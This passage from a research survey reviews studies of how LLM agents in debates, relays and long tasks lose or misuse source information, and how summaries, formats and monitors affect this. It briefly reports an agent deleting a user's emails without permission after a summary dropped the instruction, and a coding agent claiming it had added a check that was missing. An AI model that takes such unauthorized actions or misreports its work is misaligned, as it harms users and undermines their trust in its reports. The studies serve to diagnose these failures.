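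Annotators can't use every failed run. *SearchAuditor* (2026), a study of search agents, started with 1,674 wrong answers and kept 1,243. In the other runs, the answer was acceptable after all, the question or its reference answer was flawed, part of the record was missing, or the decisive evidence had never reached the agent. Dropping these runs is reasonable, but it removes some cases in which a source was absent.

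### 3,211 failed debates

Pitre and colleagues applied trace analysis to debates. They ran 7,300 tasks from eight question sets covering finance, medicine, ethics, general knowledge, programming, and questions that require facts from several documents. Most of the non-programming debates had three, five or seven agents and lasted up to five rounds. From the second round on, agents saw each other's answers, explanations and confidence ratings, and a moderator chose the final answer if they still disagreed at the end. The groups got 3,543 tasks wrong, and the researchers analyzed the 3,211 failed debates that lasted more than one round. The agents were open-weight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters, well below the strongest models of 2026, so stronger agents may fail less often or in different ways.

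The researchers chose six broad categories of error in advance. GPT-5.4-nano then summarized each failed debate and proposed three to eight short labels for what had gone wrong, with evidence from the trace. Software merged near-duplicates, and language models sorted the remaining labels into the categories. Labels that fit no category could form new error types if enough of them were similar. The final list has 26 types, and one debate can have several. The table shows the two most common types and those most directly related to the source.

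| Error type | Share of failed debates (%) |
|---|---|
| Persistent wrong framing | 62.1 |
| Premature consensus | 59.6 |
| Needed evidence not found, or applied to the wrong thing | 22.3 |
| Weak or invented evidence | 17.7 |
| Useful correction ignored | 15.4 |
| Question misread | 10.9 |
| Evidence or tool result ignored or not shared | 9.3 |
| Evidence or tool result misread | 0.4 |

Persistent wrong framing means agents keep a mistaken interpretation after a correction or a competing interpretation appears. Premature consensus means they agree before anyone has independently checked the answer.

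The low figures for ignored and misread evidence don't show that agents used their sources well, because many of the debates supplied only a question and no document to ignore. The figures also depend on how the researchers defined the categories. They labeled only one debate as sycophancy, but found that in 32.8% of the debates agents had converged without verifying the answer, often because others agreed.

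To check the labels, three people annotated each of 200 failed debates. They first described the errors in their own words, and 93.4% of these descriptions matched one of the specific error types. When they then chose from the list, their labels overlapped by 73% on average for specific types and 82% for broad categories. The automatic labels agreed well with the final human ones, with F1 scores of 0.84 and 0.91. Agreement on broad categories is less informative because 94.9% of all failed debates had an error in the recovery category, so an annotator who always chose that category would nearly always be right about it.

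### Errors in debates that succeeded

Unlike Becker and colleagues, whose experts labeled only debates that drifted, Pitre and colleagues also examined successful debates. They had GPT-5.4-nano list the errors in 500 multi-round debates that had ended correctly, without showing it the outcome or the reference answer. It found at least one error in 91.2% of them. The table gives the percentage of debates with each kind of error, with the failed debates weighted to match the mix of question sets in the successful ones.

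| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning or understanding the task | 35 | 35 |
| Using tools or evidence | 39 | 38 |
| Reaching a consensus | 51 | 93 |
| Recovering from a mistake | 37 | 94 |
| Coordination | 14 | 53 |
| Premature consensus | 20 | 71 |
| Persistent wrong framing | 8 | 60 |

Errors of reasoning and evidence were equally common in successful and failed discussions, but persistent wrong framing was 7.5 times as common in the failed ones. Pitre and colleagues conclude that successful groups also make mistakes but recover from them.

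Part of this contrast follows from the definitions. A group that keeps a wrong interpretation to the end will usually give a wrong answer, so this error should be rare among successes whatever caused it. The researchers also used a prompt that assumed the debate had failed for the failures, and an outcome-blind prompt for the successes. Communication errors were more common in successes (34.6% against 18.4%), which they attribute to the outcome-blind prompt picking up more minor problems. The difference in prompts could also hide a real gap between successes and failures in reasoning or evidence errors.

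### The order of errors

Of the errors that the researchers could place in a particular round, the most occurred in round two. Reasoning and framing errors were most prominent in round one, consensus problems grew in round two, and failures to recover made up a larger share of the errors after that. The rise in round two is partly inevitable, because agents can hardly agree too early before they have read each other's messages.

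Pitre and colleagues also looked for errors that tend to follow one another. In 11.6% of debates with premature consensus, agents later ignored a tool result, 2.8 times the rate at the same stage of debates without premature consensus. In 10.4% of debates where the group had switched back and forth between answers, agents later misread the question, 1.4 times the corresponding rate in debates without such switching. The second pattern is consistent with unstable discussions drawing agents away from the question.

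However, an earlier error does not necessarily cause a later one. A confusing question could make agents both change their answers repeatedly and misread the question. Agents were also 1.4 times as likely to reach premature consensus after ignoring a tool result, so the link between consensus and ignored evidence runs in both directions.

Question difficulty probably also explains much of the link between long debates and wrong answers. Groups that agreed in the first round were right 82.1% of the time, compared with 46.4% for groups that needed more rounds. Groups tend to agree immediately on easy questions, so this gap doesn't show that the additional rounds made the answers worse.

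### What happened to correct minorities

Pitre and colleagues compared the majority's first answer with the group's final answer in both successful and failed debates on six of the question sets. The table gives the results as percentages of all debates. The last two columns overlap with the others and show what happened when only a minority was right at first.

| Question set | Wrong majority corrected | Wrong majority kept | Right majority kept | Right majority lost | Correct minority prevailed | Correct minority suppressed |
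|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA (finance) | 12.8 | 50.3 | 34.8 | 2.0 | 6.2 | 16.3 |
| HotpotQA (several documents) | 24.9 | 33.8 | 36.4 | 4.8 | 9.9 | 12.3 |
| MuSiQue (several documents) | 16.3 | 62.7 | 19.3 | 1.8 | 6.4 | 15.2 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 13.2 | 32.5 | 52.8 | 1.4 | 7.0 | 9.2 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 56.2 | 36.6 | 6.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Ethics | 3.3 | 26.3 | 58.3 | 12.3 | 1.9 | 28.8 |
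| Overall | 20.7 | 40.6 | 35.0 | 3.6 | 5.8 | 13.5 |

Groups suppressed a correct minority more than twice as often as the minority rescued the group (13.5% against 5.8%). The imbalance was greater in larger groups, with suppression 1.4 times as common as rescue among three agents and 7 times as common among seven. A lone correct agent may face six opponents in a group of seven, compared with at most two in a group of three.

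In every set except Ethics, groups corrected a wrong majority more often than they abandoned a right one, so these figures do not mean that discussion made the groups worse overall. A simple vote on the first answers would have overruled every correct minority. The losses that Wynn and colleagues observed in live debates are therefore not universal, even among small open models.

The high recovery rate on MedQA is difficult to interpret. Pitre and colleagues link it to discussions that relied more on evidence. But 63% of the groups finished with the right answer, although only 7.2% of the debates began with a correct majority and only about 2% more had a correct minority on record. Many first answers may have been missing or unreadable rather than wrong. In half of the debates, at least one agent gave no usable answer at some point, usually because it wrote out its reasoning without choosing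 an option. Some apparent recoveries could therefore be cases where an agent or the moderator finally named an option.

### Evidence, team size and roles

The most informative result about the source material comes from an experiment in the same study. Pitre and colleagues compared setups that answered the same questions and differed in only one respect. On HotpotQA and MuSiQue, access to supporting evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Premature consensus and wrong framing also became less common. Because the researchers decided which groups received the evidence, this comparison supports a causal conclusion, which the labels alone cannot do.

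But the groups without evidence had to answer from memory, so the comparison shows the value of having a source, not whether agents that already have one would do better if they consulted it again in later rounds. The follow-up instructions were for agents to judge whether their peers had stronger evidence or reasoning, with no explicit request to reread the supporting text.

Increasing the group from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures. Reasoning errors became less common, but groups more often suppressed a minority that had the correct answer and more often failed to recover after an agent gave no answer. Adding a supervisor made agents switch answers less often but did not reduce failures overall, and assigning explicit roles had no detectable effect.

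In the role-based groups, an "evidence reader" could consult the supporting text, while agents without access had to rely on the debate history. These groups' unadjusted accuracy averaged 40.5% on MuSiQue, compared with 51% for groups that shared the evidence and 15.3% for groups without any. On HotpotQA, the averages were 72.3%, 76.3% and 35.5%, respectively. Being told about the source appears to be nearly as good as reading it on HotpotQA and clearly worse on MuSiQue. However, the groups also differed in their roles, so the gap may have another cause.

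### Lost history, derailment and ignored input

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) looked beyond debates, analyzing 1,642 traces from seven frameworks for building multi-agent systems. They sorted the errors into 14 types, covering system design, misalignment between agents, and checks of the final result. Human annotators agreed closely on the labels, with a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model that labeled traces at scale reached a kappa of 0.77.

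Three of the types concern lost or neglected information. *Loss of conversation history* (2.8% of all labels) means that the context was cut off or that an agent disregarded recent exchanges and returned to an earlier state. *Task derailment* (7.4%) means that an agent moved away from the assigned task. *Ignored other agent's input* (1.9%) means that an agent gave its peers too little weight, which is the reverse of peer anchoring. Direct violations of the task's stated requirements were more common than any of these, at 11.8%.

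These are shares of labels, not of traces. If the average trace had three labels, lost history would affect about 8% of traces. The label also covers both history that was missing from the model's context and history that was there but ignored. As *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out, such shares describe the systems and tasks in one study, not general rates for current agents.

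How often agents lose the history also depends heavily on the model. In *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) used the same 14 failure types to classify failures in 310 newer traces of an agent diagnosing faults in computer systems. The agent lost the conversation history in 24% of traces with GPT-OSS-120B, 7% with Kimi-K2 and none with Gemini-3-Flash. They write that GPT-OSS-120B forgot the alerts it was investigating as its traces grew. This is consistent with context rot, but they give no rates for traces of different lengths.

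Their comparison with successful traces also shows that raw counts of apparent errors can mislead. More than 90% of Kimi-K2's successful runs contained repeated steps, since an agent may need to query the same measurement several times to see whether a system has stabilized. Incorrect verification was a better sign of failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports it in 66% of Gemini-3-Flash's failed traces and 14% of its successful ones.

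### Agents that work through files

Coding agents can reopen their source at any time, because the instructions, files and test results remain available. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,794 runs, across seven models from 2025, in which a single agent worked in a computer terminal. They identified the decisive error behind each of the 1,184 failures. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people reviewed each failed run.

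In 57.9% of failures, the agent had ignored, forgotten or misinterpreted information that was available to it. More than half of these failures involved unverified assumptions, some of which the agent could have checked only by looking beyond the text in its context, so the category is broader than neglect of that text. In one run, an agent learned that the command `sudo` was not installed and wrongly concluded that it lacked permission to create a directory.

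Three narrower types, which together make up 23.4% of failures, are closer to neglect of the source. Agents ignored or forgot a stated requirement in 14.9% of failures, misread a command's output in 4.4%, and continued despite contrary evidence in 4.1%. A person or program reading the trace also needs the source to notice such errors. When Zhao and colleagues had another model monitor partial traces, it detected 3% of the failures caused by ignored requirements when given only the task's name, and 22% when also given the requirements.

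The median decisive error came at step 7, while the median failed run lasted 27 steps. A long history is therefore unlikely to explain most of these failures, although forgotten requirements might come later than other errors.

As in the debates, mistakes were common in successful runs, and 71% of those runs recovered from at least one. Agents responded in time to a sign of error in 92% of successful runs but only 37% of failed ones. The gap is partly due to timing, because the first visible sign of failure in failed runs came at a median of step 16, while the median failed run was already beyond recovery by step 12.

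Studies of research and coding agents suggest that agents can fail for reasons other than missing evidence. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) includes an error category for agents that retrieve relevant information but fail to use it. It also suggests that accumulated search results may distract agents from the task. *CodeTracer* (2026) reports that coding agents often find the relevant information but make the wrong changes. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), missing evidence was the most frequent error, but runs with this error were less likely to fail than runs with any of several rarer errors.

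These agents mostly worked alone. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead paired coding agents and asked each to add a different feature to the same program. The agents could exchange messages, but each worked in its own copy of the program and couldn't see the other's changes. Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent given both features.

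Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs to find the causes. In 42%, one agent had clearly described its work, but the other acted as if that work did not exist. In 32%, an agent broke a commitment, and in the remaining 26% the agents failed to exchange the necessary information or answer each other's questions. One agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had done so, but the check was missing from the merged program. Its partner could not see this, because the message was its only source of information about the code. The partner needed access to the other agent's changes, or at least a copy of the relevant lines, and deferring less to its peers would not have solved this problem.

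### Replaying failures to test their causes

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* suggests testing whether a labeled error caused a failure by asking if the failure could still have happened in the same way with that step corrected and everything before it unchanged. If so, the label probably marks a symptom. Language models that label traces can also attribute the same failure to different causes. In *MAESTRO* (2026), several judge models gave different explanations for failures even though they had received the same final response and correct answer.

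Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, tested the causes of failures by changing recorded runs. Three multi-agent systems attempted 200 web tasks each. Annotators labeled the 536 failures and marked the earliest step in each at which, judging by the trace, a correction might help. The researchers then replayed each run with the recorded outputs up to that step, gave the system a correction based on the label, and let it continue.

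Even with the model's randomness set to zero, the same failure recurred in only 68% of reruns, so a success after simply rerunning the task might have been luck. With the earlier steps held fixed, one correction at the marked step repaired 20.15% of the failures. Methods that restarted the whole task repaired at most 6.9%, even with up to three attempts.

The labels therefore helped locate errors that mattered, but nearly 80% of the failures remained. The annotators may have marked the wrong step, the correction may have been inadequate, or the system may have made another mistake later. Even people found it difficult to identify the cause, as the three annotators' kappa for the main category was only 0.62.

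Researchers could use the same method to test whether losing track of the source caused a failure. They could replay a discussion up to the first statement that contradicts the document, insert the relevant passage, and let the agents continue. As a control, they could repeat this with an unrelated passage of the same length.

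## Tests of summaries and of returning to the source

As a discussion grows, the software that runs it can keep the whole history in every prompt, replace older text with a summary, or give the agents the original material again. Returning to the original requires more reading. In the worked example, three agents that receive the 4,000-token document in all seven rounds read 84,000 tokens of it. If a 400-token summary replaced the document after the first round, they would read 19,200. The saving of 64,800 tokens is trivial for a short contract, but it would be about 6.5 million if the document and summary were a hundred times as long.

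### One agent with eight lives, or eight agents with notes

In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) built 56 small text worlds with hidden rules to measure what summaries lose. In one world, the screen shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps show how to set the dials, one button starts a timed operation, and the other completes it if the dials are right. The agent has to discover these rules by trial and error. Each attempt, or life, earns between 0 and 5 marks. The starting situation changes with each life, so the agent can reuse the rules but not a memorized sequence of moves.

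Liu compared two ways to learn over eight lives. In the first, one agent played all eight and kept its whole history. In the second, eight agents played one life each. Each received only a note of up to 300 characters from its predecessor, then wrote a new note based on that note and its own life. All six models scored at least 4.61 when given a note of that length written by the designer, so the limit left enough room for the rules.

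Every model did worse in the relay than alone. Averaged over the last four lives, GPT-6 Astra scored 4.57 alone and 4.12 in the relay, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 4.41 and 3.77. Depending on the model, the relay lost 19% to 48% of what the lone agent had gained from its history. By the eighth life, the relay had matched the lone agent's score after 2.5 to 4.1 lives.

### Summaries of summaries

The relay differs from the lone agent in three ways: the agent changes, the history shrinks to 300 characters, and each note builds on an earlier note. Liu used two more arrangements to separate the effects of these differences. In one, each new agent received the full record of all earlier lives instead of a note. In the other, each agent still played from a 300-character note, but the note's writer could read the full record.

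Let *M* be the lone agent's score, *F* the score with the full record, *C* the score with notes written from the full record, and *R* the score in the ordinary relay. The total loss is then

*M* − *R* = (*M* − *F*) + (*F* − *C*) + (*C* − *R*).

The three terms are the marks lost by changing the agent, by summarizing once and by summarizing repeatedly. The table shows them for the ten worlds where each model lost the most.

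| Model | Total loss | Changing the agent | Summarizing once | Summarizing repeatedly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.31 | −0.49 | 0.72 | 1.08 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.59 | −0.05 | 0.82 | 1.82 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.03 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.81 |

A new agent with the full record did about as well as one that had been present for the events, and slightly better when the model was Astra. Writing each note from the full record recovered 82% of the loss for Astra, 70% for Sol and 40% for Terra, a weaker model.

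These percentages are probably somewhat high. Liu selected the worlds where the relay had fallen furthest behind, and part of that gap may have been bad luck that new runs would not repeat. Across all 56 worlds, notes written from the record recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 marks that Sol lost, or 61%. Astra's 82% is also high partly because its new agents outperformed the lone agent, which makes the total loss smaller. Measured against the agents that received the full record, repeated summarizing accounts for 60% of Astra's shortfall.

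Liu argues that keeping the record takes up storage rather than context. This is true for the agent that plays, but the writer has to read a growing record. To produce the first seven notes, the writers read 28 lives in total, compared with seven in the ordinary relay.

Changing the writer's instructions had much less effect. On its ten worlds, Sol scored 1.65 in the ordinary relay, 1.98 when Liu asked it to revise the old note, and 1.57 when he asked for a ledger of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open. Lengthening the note to 1,500 characters helped more, raising the score to 3.83, but 3,000 characters brought no further gain. A 300-character note written from the full record scored 3.47.

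The notes suggest why. A correct rule in one of Sol's notes was still correct in the next 89% of the time, but a missing rule appeared in the next note only 14% of the time. The relay was much better at passing on conclusions than at reaching new ones. If a rule becomes clear only after several lives, a writer who has seen one life doesn't know which observations to keep.

This knowledge differs from the facts in a contract, which an agent can copy after a single reading. Sol lost only 0.03 marks in worlds that the lone agent solved within two lives. Liu's results therefore apply most directly to conclusions that depend on several passages. Suppose one clause sets a notice period of 60 days and a later one makes an exception. An agent that summarizes the first part of the contract may leave out a definition that matters only because of the exception. Plainly stated facts can also disappear,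 as the experiments with news articles and edited documents showed, but the writer's incomplete understanding is less likely to be the reason.

Another possible safeguard is to check a summary before relying on it. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking it against the agent's trajectory, the record of what the agent did and observed.

### Instructions that summaries leave out

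Summaries can also omit things that the writer could have copied. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied side constraints, which are instructions about how to carry out a task. In their first experiment, a user asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but told it not to act until the user said so. Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, the software replaced it with a summary, and the user then sent a message such as "continue".

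Before the summary, the agent deleted nothing in any of the 100 sessions. Afterward, it deleted emails without permission in 30 of them, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had left out the constraint. When the user restated the constraint in the first message after the summary, the number of sessions with unauthorized deletions fell to 13.

Restating the instruction therefore prevented more than half of the violations, but not all, even though the instruction was now in the latest message. The summary may have caused the remaining violations by changing the task as well as omitting the constraint. In one session, it described the job as deleting promotional and spam emails, when the user had asked only for suggestions. An agent that receives the original text again may still follow a summary that misrepresents it.

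Wang and colleagues then inserted 15 constraints into long histories of chats, tool use and web research. On average, only 17% of the constraints survived in the summary. Survival varied widely by method, from 0% for keeping only the last five turns, when the constraint came first, to 98% for GPT-5.4-mini in its best setting. The chat histories were also artificial. Each joined about 128 separate conversations, so a reasonable summary writer might assume that an instruction from the first no longer applied by the last. A further test used constraints from real software issues. The agent worked on one issue throughout, so that objection doesn't apply, but still no method kept more than 28.6% of the constraints.

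In the most successful remedy, a small model read each user message and copied any constraints into a separate list, which the software added to the summary. More than 90% of the constraints survived in all three settings. Compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96% on questions with two options, where guessing would give 50%. Processing 100,000 tokens of history took at most 13 seconds. Specifically requesting constraints in the summary prompt also helped, but on the chats this preserved fewer than 40% of them, compared with 90.3% for the separate list.

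The same approach should work for a short source document. If the software stores the document separately and adds it to every prompt, no summary can change it, though the agents could still neglect or misread it.

### Shortening a chat without summarizing its documents

Summaries can help when most of the history is repetition or abandoned attempts. *MT-OSC* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that condenses a chat every four turns. A language model writes the condensed version, following worked examples of what to copy exactly, combine or leave out. A simple rule, the Decider, blocks condensation when the user has supplied a lot of text and the assistant's replies overlap heavily, a sign that later turns keep returning to the same details.

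On math problems that a user explained gradually, condensing the chat history cut its average length from 1,260 tokens to 354, and accuracy was 84.8%, compared with 83.5% for the full history. On coding, accuracy was 77.3% with a condensed history and 74.7% with the full one. Across all ten tests, the difference in performance was not statistically significant. Accuracy on database queries rose by 2.5 points even though the average history shrank by only one token, so differences of this size may be chance. The evidence that condensing shortens chats without much harm is stronger than the evidence that it improves answers.

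Condensing did lower scores when the chat contained source material. In one test, the model had to summarize documents that arrived over several turns. Without the Decider, condensing cut the average history from 7,495 tokens to 4,086, and the score fell from 0.13 to 0.08. On a test that involved describing a table, the score fell from 0.18 to 0.09. With the Decider, the system left these histories alone, which avoided the harm but saved no tokens.

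Singh and colleagues also tried a plain summary prompt, which did worse than their method and often left out the user's instructions. In their method, the model that condenses the chat uses tokens in the background, so the method uses fewer tokens overall than keeping the full chat only as the chat gets longer. The chats had at most 12 user turns, so the results don't show what happens when a system condenses its own summaries many times.

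### Searches that end too early

*Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested these choices on a larger scale, in long web searches by four open models that could read about 200,000 to 256,000 tokens at once. The models often gave up, or gave a wrong answer they were unsure of, well before they reached their context limits. GLM-4.7 ended 58.2% of its searches this way on BrowseComp, a test with hard-to-find answers, and none of its searches there reached the limit on context or turns.

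Telling the models to keep searching barely helped, lowering GLM-4.7's rate only to 57.8%. Models gave up more often when their history contained more failed attempts, even among searches of similar length. Hard questions produce more failed attempts, and models are also more likely to fail on them, so this pattern alone doesn't prove the history caused the failures. But models also gave up on questions they usually answered correctly in other attempts.

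Xia and colleagues compared seven ways to manage the history. The table shows each method's accuracy in percent and number of tool calls per question, averaged over three benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen3.5 accuracy | Qwen3.5 calls | GLM-4.7 accuracy | GLM-4.7 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 54.4 | 16 | 51.8 | 20 |
| Summarize at a set length | 59.3 | 52 | 60.4 | 47 |
| Summarize every ten turns | 60.7 | 35 | 58.2 | 50 |
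| Summarize when progress stalls | 59.3 | 35 | 60.3 | 44 |
| Discard all tool results but the last at a set length | 60.3 | 27 | 59.5 | 31 |
| Keep tool results from the last three turns | 60.1 | 31 | 59.9 | 35 |
| Keep three turns and also summarize | 62.9 | 33 | 60.2 | 35 |
| Delegate to sub-agents that report back | 64.9 | 44 | 57.5 | 45 |

Every method improved average accuracy and used more tool calls. Discarding old results added the least overhead and did about as well as most of the summaries. Of the seven methods, sub-agents did best with Qwen3.5 and worst with GLM-4.7. Xia and colleagues conclude that delegation suits models with stronger agent skills. GLM-5.0, the strongest of the three models in a smaller comparison, fits this pattern. But Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 scored within three points of each other without any of these methods, so skill may not fully explain the difference.

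The methods seem to work mainly by making the models search longer. When Qwen3.5 summarized at 32,000 tokens instead of 64,000, the share of searches in which it gave up or gave an unsure wrong answer fell from 20.2% to 2.4%. But accuracy rose only from 45.0% to 46.6%, because the share that ended without any answer, usually at the 100-turn limit, rose from 16% to 38%.

Running several separate searches can also work. Xia and colleagues ran eight searches per question with the full history, discarded answers the model was unsure about, and took a majority vote. Average accuracy reached 69.4% for Qwen3.5 and 66.6% for GLM-4.7, higher than any result in the table. However, eight searches with Qwen3.5 take about 130 tool calls. When the number of calls was equal, the best management method still scored higher on two of the three benchmarks.

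Discarding old material is less risky here than in most discussions, because a web agent can find a discarded page again.

### Restating the user's instructions

Laban and colleagues tested whether repetition helps models that receive a task in pieces. In the "snowball" version, each user message repeated all the earlier pieces and added a new one. In the "recap" version, the user revealed the pieces as before, then told the model that its answers so far were wrong and listed all the pieces together for one more attempt. The table shows average scores on coding, database queries, math and function calls.

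| Condition | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original task in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces listed in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece at a time | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece at a time, with recap | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| One piece at a time, with snowball | 61.8 | 65.3 |

The recap recovered 44% of the loss for GPT-4o-mini and 52% for GPT-4o. Snowballing recovered 31% and 18%, respectively. Laban and colleagues put the benefit of snowballing at 15% to 20%, which matches the GPT-4o result but not the GPT-4o-mini result. They also note that the recap is unrealistic because software can't identify the last user message in advance.

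Listing all the pieces at the end of the conversation recovered about half of the loss, even though the model also got an extra attempt after a warning that its earlier answers were wrong. Giving the list in a fresh conversation recovered more than 90%. Most of the loss that remained in the original conversation therefore probably came from the conversation itself, including the model's own mistaken attempts, rather than from missing information.

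This result suggests that, in a discussion between agents, adding the contract again may recover only part of the loss if an agent's context already contains several rounds of mistaken arguments. Giving the contract to a new agent that has not read the discussion might work better. Laban and colleagues similarly advise users to collect all the requirements into one message and start a new conversation. However, the new agent would not see any useful corrections from the old discussion.

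### Rereading the source during a discussion

In many debates, the prompt already repeats the source in every round. Wynn et al. and Becker et al. both did this, and accuracy still often fell.

The clearest failure came in Gong and colleagues' two-agent test, where the second agent sometimes adopted its peer's mistakes even though it had the evidence and an instruction to prioritize it. When an agent follows its peers over what it has read, giving it the text again seems to help little.

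No published study appears to have run the same multi-agent discussion with and without the source in the later prompts, which would show how much repeating the source helps on its own. The closest positive results don't isolate this effect. Yu, Xu and colleagues passed image tokens but also used training, and Pitre and colleagues compared groups that had supporting text with groups that never saw it.

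The prompts in that study also show that a discussion can include checks that don't consult the source. Besides the "evidence reader", the groups with roles included a "verifier", which Pitre and colleagues asked to check whether proposed answers fit the question and the debate history. An agent with only the debate history can catch a contradiction between two messages, but if the evidence reader misreports 60 days as 30 and every agent repeats it, the verifier has no way to detect the error.

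### Quotations and claim checks

Requiring quotations makes it easier to see whether agents have consulted the source. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) used this approach in debates about a story that the debaters could read but the judge could not. Debaters tagged their quotations, and a program compared each one with the story and labeled it verified or unverified in later rounds. The comparison ignores minor formatting differences and needs no language model, so it takes almost no compute.

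An exact match proves only that the words appear in the source. An agent could support a claim about a 30-day notice period by quoting "payment is due within 30 days", and the quotation would pass. The program also skips any text that a debater doesn't mark as a quotation. Chen, Niu and colleagues used the same kind of check in their collaborative debates, but they tested removing it only together with two other features, so its own effect is unknown.

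A second model can judge whether a quotation supports the claim. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), this judge receives a medical question, one sentence from an answer and the passage from a clinical guideline that the sentence cites. It decides whether the passage fully supports, partly supports, fails to support or contradicts the sentence. It may not use outside knowledge, and when it can't decide between two verdicts, it must choose the less favorable one. The instructions also distinguish claims that exaggerate a point in the passage from claims that add something the passage doesn't mention.

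The judge would reject the payment example, but it can miss relevant context because it is given only the quoted passage. Suppose an agent quotes the clause that sets a 60-day notice period and leaves out the next sentence, which extends it to 90 days in the first year. The quotation fully supports the claim of 60 days, so the judge would have to accept it unless it also had the surrounding text. Checking claims also takes far more compute than string matching. If each message in the worked example contained ten claims, checking them one at a time over seven rounds would take 210 extra model calls.

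Some methods ask agents to give grounds for their claims but don't involve a source document. In *The Consistency Illusion*, Wang and Yang (2026) studied medical debates in which agents agreed on an answer for incompatible reasons. In one example, three agents recommend atropine for a slow heartbeat but give three different accounts of how it works. Wang and Yang's Grounded Debate Protocol requires each claim to name a supporting medical fact, mechanism or guideline. In the debate round, agents must also agree with, disagree with or extend a specific claim by another agent. They may change their answer only if a peer offers better grounds or they find a factual error in their own reasoning.

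The protocol needed no extra model calls and made the output about 9% longer. On exam questions, agreement between the agents' reasoning rose from 0.892 to 0.952 on a scale from 0 to 1. This score depends mainly on how similar the agents' sentences are in meaning, so a shared format can raise it. Some of the increase appeared before the agents had read each other's messages, when the score was 0.912 with the protocol and 0.895 without it.

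The measure also doesn't assess whether the reasoning is correct. The agents supply the supporting facts from memory, and the protocol has no step for looking them up. Two agents that misstate the same guideline in similar words could still score well.

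## Tests of structured messages, limited visibility and monitors

Designers can also prescribe a format for agents' messages, limit which messages each agent reads, or add a monitor that steps in when a discussion seems to be going wrong.

### Message formats in a relay

*Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026) tested whether a message's format affects how many facts survive a relay. A program wrote short briefs about software migrations, incident responses and logistics jobs. Each brief contained twelve facts, such as a deadline, a budget and the name of the person in charge. Six agents then passed the brief along. Each saw only the previous message and had to reissue the complete brief in a prescribed format.

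Zeng compared five formats:

- free prose
- precise prose, with an instruction to convey every fact and copy names, numbers and codes exactly
- JSON, a common data format, with six fixed fields such as "people" and "constraints"
- triples, with a subject, a relation and an object on each line
- key–value lines, with a separate label for each fact

After each handoff, a strong model answered twelve questions using only the latest message, and a program compared its answers with the original facts.

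When the agents used DeepSeek-v4-flash, a strong model, at least 97.3% of the facts survived all six handoffs in every format. Precise prose, which took one sentence of instruction, preserved 100% of the facts, and JSON with a fixed schema preserved 99.8%. The JSON messages were longer, at 194 tokens compared with 143 for precise prose, and the model generated more hidden reasoning before writing them. Including that reasoning, precise prose used about 63% fewer tokens than JSON.

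The format mattered much more when the agents used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model. The table shows the percentage of facts that still appeared in their original wording.

| Format | After one handoff | After six handoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Precise prose | 94.7 | 81.5 |
| Free prose | 87.3 | 70.7 |
| JSON | 84.2 | 80.0 |
| Triples | 83.0 | 64.5 |
| Key–value lines | 72.5 | 59.3 |

The small model lost many facts when it first converted the brief to JSON, but few after that. The question-based scores show the same pattern. Over the last five handoffs, JSON lost 4.7 percentage points and the other formats lost 14.2 to 21.8. Zeng suggests that the fixed fields give every fact a stable place. Key–value lines lack fixed fields and had no such advantage, which fits this explanation, but models' familiarity with JSON could also explain the result. Precise prose was still slightly ahead of JSON after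 six handoffs. If each format kept losing facts at its own average rate, JSON would overtake precise prose at about the ninth or tenth handoff.

About 99% of the small model's JSON messages were valid, so a program that checked only the format would have accepted nearly all of them, even though roughly a quarter of the facts were missing or wrong by the end.

The strong model's results differ greatly from those of Ao and colleagues, whose five-stage relay performed at about the level of guessing by the end. Zeng attributes this difference to the task, since the stages in such relays transform the content, whereas these agents only had to copy it. Giving the strong model a small analysis task at each handoff made its messages 24% to 53% longer but hardly changed how many facts survived. However, Zeng did not test agents that had to summarize or edit the brief, and the two models differ in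 more than capability. The results therefore don't show how strong a model must be before the format stops mattering.

### Formats also preserve errors

Zeng also tested whether a format helps agents correct mistakes. After the third handoff in the small model's relays, a program replaced the name of the person in charge with a plausible wrong one. The agents kept the wrong name about as often as the right one. Depending on the format, the wrong name was still there after the sixth handoff in 83% to 100% of relays, while the right name survived in 86% to 100% of copies of the same relays without the replacement.

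The error had no detectable effect on the other eleven facts, although the test was too small to rule out a modest loss in some formats.

Nothing else in the brief implied the right name, so no agent could have worked it out. Structure might help more when facts constrain each other. If a message about a contract with a 60-day notice period has fields for the date of notice, the end date and the notice period, a program can check that the dates are 60 days apart and that the period matches. Without such a check, a message that wrongly gives the period as "30 days" would still be valid. Zeng did not test errors of this kind.

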